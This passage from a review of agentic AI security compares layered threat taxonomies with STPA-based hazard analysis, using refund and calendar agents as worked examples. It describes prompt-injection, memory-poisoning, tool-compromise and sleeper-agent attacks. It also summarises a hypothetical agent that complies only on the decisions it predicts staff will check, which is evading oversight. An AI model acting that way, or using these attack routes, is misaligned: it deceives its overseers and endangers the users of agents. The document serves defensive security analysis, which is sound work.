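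Chu concludes from the theorem that a rational attacker will choose whichever layer has no defence. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using three layers: how content enters the agent, whether the model recognises it as malicious, and whether the surrounding software blocks the action. A successful attack normally has to get past all three, so strengthening any one of them helps the defender. The disagreement is about whether layers are alternative entrances or stages on one route, and for an injected document they are mostly stages.

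Han also found, in small tests with 20 runs per condition, that labelling content as untrusted on entry made the model much better at recognising malicious instructions. Chu recommends a similar label for tool results. Chu thinks nearly every attack on the tool layer succeeds because the agent treats those results as authoritative, when the outside world should rank below the developer, the operator and the user. But a label on a tool result only helps if it changes how the model handles that result, so this defence depends on two layers working together.

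### Why the layers needed a time axis

A layer identifies only where an attack acts, so Chu adds four time classes based on the delay between planting a payload and the harm it does. These classes are unrelated to OWASP's threat numbers, though both use labels that begin with T.

- T1: the harm occurs within the same call to the model.
- T2: the payload stays in the context and acts later in the same session.
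- T3: the agent saves the payload to memory and acts on it in a later session.
- T4: sessions don't limit the gap. Either a backdoor in the model waits for a trigger, or the agent's behaviour drifts gradually with no payload at all.

The help-desk attack is T3. A defender could monitor the right layer one session at a time and see only a normal write to memory and, six weeks later, a normal read. Catching the attack requires an audit that connects the two sessions. An attack that manipulates the memory search during a single session is also in layer 3 but needs a different defence.

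So the layer alone doesn't determine the defence, which weakens Chu's claim that decisions about where to put defences follow from the layer. The time classes aren't fully independent of the layers either, because T3 requires a write to memory and the backdoor form of T4 requires a payload in the model's weights or training data. The theorem is about where a payload appears, so it is harder to apply to gradual drift, which has no payload.

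### What the survey found

Chu searched four databases, kept 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026, and sorted them by layer and time class into a grid of 28 cells. Some papers fit several cells, so there were 144 placements. Only nine of these, or 6.3%, fall in the region that Chu calls under-studied, layers 5 to 7 at T3 and T4. Chu also believes that this region contains the most severe threats, but this is a judgement, because Chu coded the papers only by layer and time class.

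The 6.3% figure is close to what we would expect if layer and time were unrelated. Layers 5 to 7 hold 38 of the 144 placements, and T3 and T4 hold 39, so about 10 would fall in the overlap by chance (38 × 39 ÷ 144 ≈ 10.3). Chu found nine. Researchers have paid less attention to the upper layers and to slow attacks, but the figures show no sign that they have especially neglected the combination.

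Chu coded all the papers alone, assigning unclear cases to the lower layer and the faster time class. This rule pushes doubtful papers out of the under-studied region, but the effect is probably small, because recoding the eight most doubtful papers changed the region's count by at most two.

A more worrying case is Chu's worked example of a paper on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. Chu notes that the paper involves no write to memory but still places it under T3, which requires one. Chu also counts the paper under Governance, despite describing its treatment of governance as discussion, not contribution. A second coder might well have produced a noticeably different grid.

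In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials. Most of the evidence concerned prompts, memory and tools in single agents, with less on persistent attacks and complex groups of agents. They caution that this describes the studies they selected and doesn't prove a gap in the whole field. Still, two reviews with different coding schemes have now found broadly similar patterns.

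The shortage of tests may matter more than the shortage of papers. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks that Chu surveyed includes T3 or T4 attacks, so a company has no standard benchmark for comparing two products marketed as defences against slow memory poisoning.

### One OWASP label, several defences

Chu also tests whether layers give better guidance than labels for types of attack. Chu matches each of five documented attacks to its closest entry in OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications, then checks whether attacks with the same label need the same defence.

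Two of them fall under "Insecure Plugin Design". In one, a malicious email tool secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. Chu places this in the Ecosystem layer and recommends verifying the tool's description before the agent loads it. In the other, text in a software project's files led GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to run an attacker's commands. This attack belongs to the Tool Execution layer, where Chu recommends isolating tools and marking file contents as untrusted.

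Two more attacks fall under "Prompt Injection". One uses an image that spreads from agent to agent, and Chu's defences against it are authentication between agents and a mix of different models. The other adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt, and the defence is to train the model against such strings. In the text, Chu describes the fifth attack, which poisons a document store, as another prompt injection, but the accompanying table lists it under "Training Data Poisoning". Going by the table, the test therefore has two pairs of attacks with matching labels.

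Two pairs are enough to show that a broad label can hide differences that matter to a defender. They are weaker evidence for dividing threats by layer, because Chu chose the attacks, interpreted some of the OWASP labels and selected the defences. OWASP's newer list for agents has separate entries for supply chains, memory poisoning and communication between agents, so some of these collisions would probably disappear with that list. Chu's test also counts against LASM, because two attacks on the memory layer can need different defences depending on their timing.

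### The same threat in different layers

Independent schemes often put a familiar threat in different places, which suggests that their layers don't reflect natural divisions in an agent. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) propose a third seven-layer scheme, called MAAIS, organised around security controls. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) puts the technical threats to an agent's components in a single "Core" layer. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes a four-layer scheme by Wong and Saade, based on an agent's functions.

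| Scheme | Tool misuse | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| LASM | Layer 4, Tool Execution | Layer 3, Memory |
| MAESTRO | Layer 7, Agent Ecosystem | Layer 2, Data Operations |
| MAAIS | Layer 4, Agent Execution and Control | Layer 2, Data Security, with access to memory in layer 4 |
| Core layer | Core | Core |
| Wong and Saade | Action | Memory |

Each choice is defensible, because the schemes divide an agent for different purposes. For example, Chu asks which data carries the attack, while Arora and Hastings ask which controls would stop it. Arora and Hastings also match their layers to 12 of the adversary tactics in MITRE's ATLAS. They match eight of those tactics to two layers each.

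Baek and colleagues avoid the problem by letting categories overlap. They label each threat by the parts of the agent it affects, the boundaries it crosses and the security properties it violates. A malicious document can then count as a threat to reasoning, memory and actions at once. The labels don't record the order in which these were affected, so an analyst still has to work it out.

This disagreement makes layer numbers ambiguous. "A layer 4 problem" means a tool problem in LASM but a server or container problem in MAESTRO, so a supplier and a customer using different schemes could send it to different teams. Research findings about a layer in one scheme also don't carry over to the layer with the same number in the other. The layers 5 to 7 that Chu describes as under-studied cover coordination, ecosystem and governance, while layers 5 to 7 in MAESTRO cover monitoring, security and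 the agent ecosystem. Two companies can avoid the confusion by naming the component and data involved, such as "a false entry in the agent's long-term memory", instead of a layer number.

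## STPA: tracing threats to unsafe control actions

A false entry in an agent's long-term memory does no harm until the agent acts on it. STPA works backwards from harm. An analyst lists unwanted outcomes, identifies the commands that could cause them, and then looks for reasons a controller might give those commands. Possible reasons include catalogued threats and unintentional errors.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

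STPA rests on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. She traces accidents to inadequate control, which is possible even when no part is broken. Many older methods instead treat an accident as a chain of failures, so preventing it means making the parts more reliable or putting barriers between them.

The Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. Its software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, detected by sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated, as the engineers knew they would. The software registered the vibration as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas explain that the software's requirements didn't mention the vibration, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running then. The software engineers had started it early to even out the processor load.

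A security measure can cause a loss in the same way. A car rental company in Washington State installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled rental cars while ferries were carrying them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

Leveson and Thomas argue that studying parts separately works only under certain conditions. One is that the parts are not subject to feedback loops, but agents have feedback loops by design. Another is that an analyst can examine interactions one pair at a time. MAESTRO's search for cross-layer threats adds interactions to a layered analysis, but largely by comparing pairs of layers. Their argument is the best theoretical reason to expect a layered review of an agent to miss something.

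### Losses and hazards

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order and recommends a decision, which a human approver accepts or rejects. If the approver accepts, the agent sends a command to the payment system, which pays the customer.

The first step of STPA is to agree on the losses. The shop could lose money (L-1), or a customer could go without money that the shop owes (L-2). The analyst then identifies the hazards that lead to these losses:

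- **H-1:** The shop has paid more in refunds on an order than it owes. (L-1)
- **H-2:** The shop has not paid a refund it owes within the promised 14 days. (L-2)

A hazard should describe the whole system, not one part or one cause. "The agent invents a refund policy" could cause H-1, but is not itself a hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system should never be in. "The agent can spend the shop's money" is not a hazard, because the agent needs this ability to do its job.

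Separating hazards from losses keeps attention on what the shop can control. The shop can avoid overpaying a customer, even though it can't make the customer return the money. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out, such as "refunds on an order must never exceed what the shop owes". If that constraint fails, a further one requires the shop to notice the overpayment and try to recover the money.

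Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards when there are more than about seven to ten. The list can be short because it leaves out the causes of hazards. The two refund hazards would stay the same if the shop changed its language model or replaced the agent with a clerk.

### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws who controls what. The refund system has two control loops, one above the other.

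| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Agent | Control action: accept or reject a refund |
| Agent | Payment system | Control action: issue a refund |
| Payment system | Agent | Feedback: the result of the payment |
| Agent | Approver | Feedback: a summary of the request and a recommendation |

The agent is both a process controlled by the approver and the controller of the payment system. It also receives customers' messages and order records, which are neither commands nor feedback.

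Every controller has a process model, which is its representation of the process it controls, and some way of choosing commands based on that model. For example, when a thermostat reads 15°C, its process model represents the room as cold.

The analyst can use these ideas to work out what feedback each controller needs. The agent is responsible for paying each refund once, so it has to know whether it has already paid, and the payment system must supply that information. The approver is responsible for rejecting refunds that the shop doesn't owe, and so has to know what the customer bought and returned. In this design, the approver learns that only from the agent's summary. If the agent has the facts wrong, it passes the error on to the person who should catch it. The analyst can see this problem in the drawing before considering any threats.

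Missing feedback can be mistaken for a faulty part or a careless person. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of a real aircraft's nose as it comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Stronger pedals would still have left pilots without that cue, which a software change would provide.

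The arrows in a control structure show only that a path exists between components. Leveson and Thomas warn readers not to confuse control with obedience. For example, an approver can send a rejection, but the agent may not follow it. Control structures therefore suit language models, which sometimes ignore instructions. For the same reason, a box labelled "human approver" should not count as a safeguard until the analyst has examined how the approval could fail.

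### Four ways to issue a refund badly

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and considers how it could lead to a hazard. For the agent's refund command, the results look like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not issue a refund that the shop owes and the approver has accepted | H-2 |
| Given | The agent issues a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded in full | H-1 |
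| Wrong time or order | The agent issues a refund before the approver has decided whether the shop owes it | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps paying monthly instalments after the customer has received the full amount | H-1 |

The "wrong duration" row applies only to commands that continue over time, so the example assumes that the shop repays cancelled annual plans in instalments. Stopping the instalments too soon would cause H-2. The row would be empty for a shop that makes only single payments.

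Each full entry names the controller, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because an unsafe command may look normal. An instruction to pay a customer $120 for a particular order is correct the first time, but an identical second instruction is unsafe. A filter that examined each command on its own would let both through.

The same table works for people. An approver who takes three weeks to accept a valid refund causes H-2, even if the agent does everything right.

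Every unsafe control action also yields a requirement, such as "the agent must not issue a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded in full". In *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), each requirement can be traced to the hazard and loss behind it. This helps when someone wants to remove a check that slows the system down and nobody remembers why it is there.

### How a wrong belief pays a customer twice

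The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. Suppose the approver accepts a refund of $120 and the agent sends the command. The payment system pays the customer but is busy and takes 40 seconds to confirm. The software that runs the agent's tools returns a timeout error after 30 seconds, so the agent concludes that the payment failed. It has instructions to retry failed payments, so it sends the command again, and the customer receives $240.

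The agent's process model wrongly listed the order as unpaid after the shop had already paid it. Given that belief, trying again was reasonable. The timeout, the retry rule and the payment system all worked as designed, so, as with the lander, a search for a broken part would find nothing. A more careful AI model might check the payment's status before retrying, but only if the developers had given it a tool for doing so.

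Process models are harder to inspect in agents than in conventional software. An engineer can look up the variable that the lander's computer used to record touchdown. An agent's process model depends on its context, stored memories and training, so the analyst usually has to infer it from what the agent could have read.

### Thomas's method for building scenarios

Practitioners told John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, that the step for finding unsafe control actions worked well but that writing scenarios felt ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, answers this complaint with four classes of scenario and a fixed form of words for each. Applied to the second refund, they are:

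| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller has correct feedback but gives the command anyway | The agent has a confirmation of the payment but accepts the customer's word that it never arrived |
| Unsafe feedback | The feedback does not show the true situation | The confirmation arrives after the timeout |
| Unsafe control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | A faulty message queue delivers the agent's original command twice |
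| Unsafe process behaviour | The process receives no command but acts as if it had | The payment system crashes, restarts and repeats its last batch of payments |

The classes depend first on whether the agent gave the second command. If it did, its feedback either showed that the shop had already paid or failed to show this. If it didn't, the payment system either received a command anyway or acted without one. These four classes cover every case, so an analyst who has nothing under one of them knows where to look next.

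That completeness is limited, because the classes don't identify the specific causes within them and don't help with an unsafe control action that the analyst never wrote down. Still, they lead the analyst to examine the control path and the controlled process, where something can go wrong without any fault in the agent, so a review of the agent alone would miss it.

Thomas recommends looking for solutions at this abstract level before working out detailed causes. The solution can be in a different part of the system from where the trouble began. The shop could make the payment system refuse to refund any order that it has already refunded in full. This would stop the retry after a timeout, the duplicate from the queue and the payment to a persuasive customer. It might not help after the crash, because the payment system itself is then at fault.

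The new rule also creates a problem when a bank returns a payment, for instance because the customer has closed the account. The shop still owes the money, but the payment system refuses to send it again, which leads to H-2. The approver therefore needs a command to reopen an order, and the analyst has to work out how that command could be unsafe too. A shop that listed only ways to overpay would probably miss this problem until customers complained.

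To find the detailed causes, the analyst can ask the people who know the system. Thomas reports that in one real project this took under 15 minutes for a class of scenario. A more rigorous option is to go through the parts of a generic controller: its responsibilities, how it makes decisions, its beliefs and how it updates them, its current mode, and any other inputs. With the refund agent, the analyst might find that the developers told it to put customer satisfaction first, which would help explain why it accepted the customer's word over the payment record.

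Thomas lists 14 applications of the new method, in fields including nuclear power, aviation, cars and online software, and reports that all of them uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. One found catastrophic flaws in an aircraft's control systems after certification but shortly before the aircraft entered service. These results are impressive, but Thomas developed the method and took part in many of the projects. He acknowledges that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it isn't clear whether it takes longer to use.

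### Attackers as one cause among others

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA. Young and Leveson focus on how the system's structure allowed it to enter a vulnerable state that a threat could exploit, whereas security analysts usually treat the threat as the immediate cause of a loss. Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security.

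In practice, little changes until the fourth step. The losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions stay the same whether or not anyone means harm. In that step, the analyst writes scenarios and adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones.

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) illustrates this with a fire sprinkler. The loss is a building on fire, and the hazard is that the system doesn't suppress the fire in time. The unsafe control action is a delay between detecting smoke and starting the sprinkler. One possible cause is an attacker feeding the controller false information, which makes its process model wrong. The recommendations include a well-maintained fire extinguisher, which lets people fight the fire without relying on the controller. The extinguisher would be just as useful if a dirty smoke sensor caused the delay.

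In the refund case, a customer who has already received the money could send the agent a forged bank notice saying that the payment bounced. The agent may believe the notice over the true confirmation it has and order a second refund, the same unsafe control action as in the timeout case. The payment system's block on paying twice would stop the second payment in both cases, even if the shop doesn't know who forged the notice or that it is forged.

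The best argument for starting with what must not happen is that attackers can keep inventing new tricks, but a refund command can cause an overpayment in only a limited number of ways. A defence at the command therefore works against tricks that nobody has catalogued yet.

An attacker, unlike a timeout, can look for another route once the shop has fixed the retry problem. A fraudster who learns that the payment system refuses second refunds may send the forged notice to the approver instead, because the approver can reopen the order. The analyst therefore has to consider what a particular opponent knows and would try next, which a control structure doesn't show. STPA-Sec also has trouble with data theft because, according to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, it leaves out problems that are critical for security but not for safety.

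### Where a catalogue entry attaches

A catalogue can supply many of the deliberate causes. Each cause affects some point in a control loop, and five points are enough for the refund agent. They are Thomas's four classes, with the process model separated from the rest of the controller. This separation is useful for agents because an attacker can corrupt an agent's stored memory without changing how it makes decisions, and corrupted memory needs a different repair from altered decision-making.

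| Attachment point | What goes wrong | Entry in OWASP's Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Hidden text in a customer's message makes the agent approve whatever the customer wants | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Process model | A false entry in the agent's memory marks a refunded order as unpaid | Memory & Context Poisoning |
| Command path | An attacker records a genuine refund command and sends it again | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, if the payment system is also an agent |
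| Feedback path | A compromised payment tool reports that a successful payment failed | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Controlled process | A compromised payment tool pays refunds that nobody ordered | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |

The supply chain entry appears twice because a compromised tool can either mislead the agent or act without it, and each case needs a different defence. If the tool misreports payments, the agent needs a second source of information, such as the shop's bank statement. More information won't help the agent prevent refunds that the tool pays by itself, so for those the shop needs a spending limit that the tool can't override.

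Some entries don't attach to any of these points because they describe the unsafe act, not its cause. Tool Misuse is the clearest case, since an agent that issues a refund it shouldn't has misused a tool, whatever the reason. In STPA, the analyst records this as an unsafe control action in the third step and still has to find the cause.

This distinction also explains how OWASP's documents could give the attack on Amazon's coding agent two labels. In an STPA scenario, the supply chain compromise is the cause, and the tool misuse is the unsafe control action.

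Threats attach to the approver's loop at the same points. OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation entry, which covers misleading explanations, attaches to the feedback path from the agent to the approver. The remedy is to show the approver the order and payment records in a view the agent hasn't written.

### STPA applied to AI since 2025

Much recent work aims to make STPA faster or easier for people who build AI systems. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that developers rarely use hazard analysis because it takes too long and requires expertise they don't have. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o do much of the analysis under human supervision. Their example was a harmless-looking application that recommends hiking trails.

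The model helped Hong and colleagues identify 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Identifying hazards from all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. One hazard was that the application might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. They write that they wouldn't have anticipated many of the hazards without a systematic analysis.

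They then designed controls for three of the 50 hazards and used STPA to check those controls for weaknesses. They had planned a dashboard for monitoring the application, but found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly, or continue to do so after receiving too many notifications.

The long list also shows what can go wrong when hazards become easy to generate. It has fifty hazards, at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend. One of them is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. An analyst who accepts it as a hazard has already chosen a solution. Hong and colleagues use their example to illustrate a position, so it doesn't show how well other developers would do with the method.

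Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, focus on how people lose control of AI systems. They study a simple loop in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, and they sort the possible causes by whether they arise in the controller, its process model, the controlled process, or the routes for commands and feedback. They provide a table of prompts for analysts to use in STPA's fourth step.

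They tried the table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an agent to flag chat messages that may contain bomb threats. Staff check a sample of its decisions. In one scenario, the agent can predict which decisions the staff will check and follows its instructions only for those, so the feedback looks fine while threats go unflagged. In another, staff decide to update the search terms, but testing and approval take so long that the people they are watching change their language first.

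Another scenario shows why more obedience isn't always safer. The staff order the agent to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent realizes this would overwhelm them with false alarms and refuses. The staff notice the refusal and force it to comply, which makes a missed threat more likely. Here the human's command is the unsafe control action, and an analyst who treated every departure from instructions as the hazard would wrongly recommend enforcing compliance.

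Barrett and colleagues studied only systems already in operation and left out malicious people, groups of interacting agents, and AI systems that act as controllers. For the refund agent, their table would therefore help with the approver's supervision of the agent but not with the agent's commands to the payment system. They didn't compare their approach with others and don't claim it is the best. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) had already applied the full method to an AI system, and Barrett and colleagues cite it as evidence that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

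*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a war game in which one person supervised a swarm of surveillance drones through an AI agent. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version of the method to plan its attacks.

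The two teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked loss of life first and the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first. Both teams also found most of the same hazards, which supports the claim that hazards don't depend on the details of a design. The defenders missed one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

The teams differed much more over specific attacks. The attackers came up with 21, and the defenders had not anticipated 11 of them. One successful attack exploited a feature that worked as designed. The drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous, so the attackers created ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real intruders. The defenders had no protection against this. Neither team used a different kind of analysis, so the exercise can't show whether defenders who worked through a list of layers would have anticipated more.

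## Using both: a calendar agent worked through

A control structure shows which commands could cause harm, so people who favour using both frames use it to decide what must not happen. It doesn't show which software component an attacker would break into or who would have to fix it, so they use MAESTRO's layers to find that out.

The refund agent shows why someone might want both. Its control structure has a single box for the payment system, which looks the same whether the shop runs the payment software on its own server or rents it from another company. The difference matters to an attacker, and an analyst going through MAESTRO's layers would probably notice it. But the same analyst could fill in all seven layers without writing down that the shop must not pay a refund twice.

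Safety engineers combined the two kinds of diagram before companies had language-model agents. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for systems like power grids and water networks, where software controls physical equipment. The analyst draws the control loops, as in ordinary STPA, and then maps them onto the physical components that carry them out. One arrow may stand for a command that passes through several machines, and a weakness in any of them could change or stop the command. An engineer who learns of a flaw in one machine can use the mapping to look up which commands it affects and which hazards could follow.

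*HVA_CPS proposal* uses one type of attack to argue for both views. Industrial plants often have a control system, which runs the equipment, and a protection system, which steps in when something goes wrong. An attacker who combines flaws in several components could make the control system create a danger and keep the protection system from responding. Finding such a combination requires examining the whole system as well as its parts, because each flaw might seem minor on its own, and someone reviewing only the whole might not know that one attacker could reach them all.

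Some users of MAESTRO have also started to trace causes and effects. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the developers of the code scanner TITO found when they adopted MAESTRO that they couldn't treat its layers as mere labels. The scanner identifies the layer where a behaviour starts, then traces the inputs that led to it and the actions that follow. An analyst collects much the same information to draw the arrows in a control structure.

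### What the calendar agent must not do

The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues describe has only three tools (`list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`), so it is small enough to work through using both frames. They deliberately chose a narrow agent because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for one with a very wide scope.

Their analysis starts with the people the agent affects, who include the user and the other people at a meeting. For each person, they list what that person values and invert it to get a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information (L-1). Attendees value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about a change (L-2). They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements:

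- **REQ1:** Emails about an event must contain only its essential details (time, location, title and description). They must leave out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent updates an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

Doshi and colleagues mention other mistakes, such as moving a high-priority meeting or deleting a critical event, but don't write requirements for them. An agent could move a board meeting to 3 a.m. and still satisfy both REQ1 and REQ2 if it promptly told everyone. That is fine for a worked example, but a company using the agent would need at least one more requirement.

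A model may interpret a requirement in ordinary language differently from one day to the next, and a program can't check it. So they turn each requirement into a specification that a program can check:

- **SPEC1:** All details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. The user may confirm privacy labels. Every `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to the recipient.
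- **SPEC2:** Directly after every `update_event` call, the agent must send one email to each attendee.

SPEC1 is an example of information flow control, in which software labels data and blocks any movement of it that breaks a rule. The part about derived information matters because an email could mention "a treatment at noon" without quoting the appointment's title. This part is also the hardest to apply, because the results of `list_events` join the model's context. Under a strict reading, everything the model writes afterwards would be private, including the new time of Bob's meeting. One suggested solution is to mask unrelated events before the agent writes the email.

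They want separate software to intercept every tool call and enforce the specifications through four tiers of rules. A blocklist forbids certain flows, such as private data going into an email. A "mustlist" requires others, such as a notice to each attendee after an update. An allowlist lets safe actions through without user confirmation, including the first notice to each attendee. For anything ambiguous or high-stakes, such as an email that might need to include something private, the software prompts the user to confirm.

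Doshi and colleagues tested this design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model contains execution steps, tools, and messages labelled with their confidentiality and integrity. They define a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorised to receive it. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a limited length. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an external email. With the policies and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

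The result is good evidence that the policies can block the leak without making the agent useless. But it applies to a model of the agent in which the labels are correct and every tool call is checked. At the time of the paper, the software that would intercept a real agent's calls was planned but not yet built.

### The agent's control structure

In Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's outline, STPA-Sec includes a control structure and a list of unsafe control actions. The published steps for the calendar agent go from stakeholders to losses to requirements and include neither. The control structure below is therefore new, based on the published description of the agent. The hazards, unsafe control actions and layer tags are also new.

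The two losses lead to two hazards:

- **H-1:** Private details of an event are in a place where someone outside the event can read them. (L-1)
- **H-2:** For more than five minutes, an attendee has a different time for a meeting from the one in the calendar. (L-2)

The five-minute limit is an assumption, since REQ2 only requires the agent to act promptly. Some limit is necessary because every change to a meeting creates a short period when the attendees don't know about it.

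The drawing has eight arrows. The user adds events to the calendar and sees them there, which gives one command arrow and one feedback arrow. Another two arrows connect the agent and the user, because the agent asks whether to move a meeting and the user decides. The agent commands the calendar through `update_event`. The calendar returns the result of that call and, when the agent requests it, the list of events. The agent also commands the email system through `send_email`, which presumably returns a confirmation or an error.

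Attendees receive emails, but none of the three tools lets the agent read replies. One reason Doshi and colleagues give for using an agent here is that it may negotiate by email. With these tools, it could propose 3 p.m. to Bob and miss his reply saying no.

### Six threats on both frames

The table places six threats from OWASP's taxonomy on each frame. The middle column follows the lists that Huang gives for MAESTRO's layers.

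| Threat | Place in MAESTRO | Place in the control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Layer 7 | A harmful `update_event` or `send_email` command, whatever its cause |
| Goal manipulation | Layer 7 | The agent's decision-making, through instructions hidden in an event |
| Poisoned stored data | Layer 2, as data tampering | The agent's process model, through false events in the calendar |
| Cascading false information | Cross-layer | The loop from the agent to the calendar and back |
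| Overwhelmed human approver | None | The user, through the agent's questions |
| Untraceable actions | Layer 7, as repudiation | None |

OWASP gives an example of tool misuse very similar to the calendar agent case. An attacker hides instructions in text that an office assistant will read. The assistant then searches the user's data for something sensitive and sends it to the attacker in a calendar invitation, without using email. If the calendar shows changes to everyone at a meeting, the calendar agent might leak information in a similar way, for instance by writing the reason for the move in the description of Bob's meeting. SPEC1 makes the appointment's details private to Bob, but its explicit ban covers only `send_email`. A company could close this gap by applying the same ban to any `update_event` call that changes what other people can see.

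The published agent has no long-term memory, so poisoned stored data must mean false data in the calendar. A stranger might send an invitation to a fake meeting to make the user look busy, and the agent would then try to resolve a conflict that doesn't exist. The same invitation could contain a hidden instruction, which would be goal manipulation. Both attacks reach the agent through the results of `list_events`, even though they belong to different MAESTRO layers.

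False information can also cascade without an attacker. Suppose the agent misreads the user's answer and moves the weekly team meeting to Thursday afternoon instead of Tuesday. The next day, it sees the meeting on Thursday and moves a client's call to make room. The agent has treated its own mistake as fact because it read it from the calendar, and now the client has to change plans too. The closest of Huang's cross-layer categories is a goal misalignment cascade, but that describes a wrong goal spreading between agents, while here one agent is misled by false information it entered itself.

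A user who is overwhelmed by approval requests and approves everything has no obvious place in the layers. Huang describes a pattern in which people work alongside an agent, but its threat is an attacker who manipulates human input to teach the agent bad behaviour. In the control structure, the user is a controller who can make bad decisions because the agent asks too many questions or poor ones.

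OWASP recommends limiting the number of notifications and automating low-risk approvals, which the allowlist would help to do. It also recommends AI-written explanations that help reviewers decide faster. The control structure gives a reason for caution, because an explanation written by the calendar agent would speed up the user's decisions without providing an independent check on the agent's mistakes.

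### Four unsafe control actions

The next table gives one unsafe control action of each type. The agent is the controller in every case.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not send a notice after it has moved a meeting | H-2 |
| Given | The agent sends an email containing the title of a private appointment to someone outside it | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent sends a notice of a new time before the calendar has accepted the change | H-2, if the calendar rejects it |
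| Wrong duration | The agent stops sending notices before it has reached every attendee | H-2 |

The "wrong duration" example needs some interpretation, because each tool call is a single event. In the table, the notices about one change count as a single command that lasts until everyone has received one. A stricter analyst could leave that row empty and count each missing email under "not given". Either way, this failure can happen if the agent reaches its tool-call limit after emailing three of a meeting's eight attendees.

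SPEC1 rules out the email with the private title, and SPEC2 rules out both the missing notice and the incomplete series of notices. Neither rules out the notice sent too early, because SPEC2 requires emails after every update but doesn't forbid one before it.

SPEC2 also applies whenever the agent calls `update_event`, even if the calendar rejects the change. If the calendar rejected an update because someone else owns the meeting, a literal reading of SPEC2 would still require the agent to tell every attendee about a move that never happened. Bob would arrive at 3 p.m., three hours late. A better version would require the notices after each *successful* update and forbid them before it.

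That correction depends on the agent and the checking software both getting feedback on whether the update succeeded. If confirmation is slow, they have to wait or check the calendar again, because retrying the update and sending another round of emails would add to the confusion.

### Joining the two frames

The layers come in once the analyst has the drawing and the unsafe control actions:

1. Tag every controller, command and feedback arrow with a MAESTRO layer.
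2. Place each catalogue entry on the controllers or arrows it would affect.
3. For each unsafe control action, follow the arrows back from the command, write a loss scenario for each layer they lead to, and send it to the team that owns that layer.
4. Examine any entry without an arrow and any arrow without an entry.

The tagging has precedent. Mudryi and colleagues matched a browsing agent's main components to layers before they looked for threats. *Beyond the Mandate* gives separate layer tags to the places where an attacker can act and to the threats. Separate tags are useful here because a hidden instruction sits in the calendar's data (layer 2) but works by influencing the model (layer 1).

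For the calendar agent, each arrow gets the layer of the component it starts from, since that is usually where someone would fix a problem. The agent is in two layers because its model (layer 1) decides what to do and its framework (layer 3) makes the tool calls. The calendar is in layer 2 because it stores the agent's data. The user and the email system are in layer 7.

| Arrow | What passes along it | Layer | Threats from the six |
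|---|---|---|---|
| User to calendar | New and edited events | 7 | None |
| Calendar to user | The events the user sees | 2 | Poisoned stored data |
| Agent to user | Questions about conflicts | 1 and 3 | Overwhelmed approver |
| User to agent | Approvals and refusals | 7 | Overwhelmed approver |
| Agent to calendar | `update_event` commands | 1 and 3 | Tool misuse; cascading false information |
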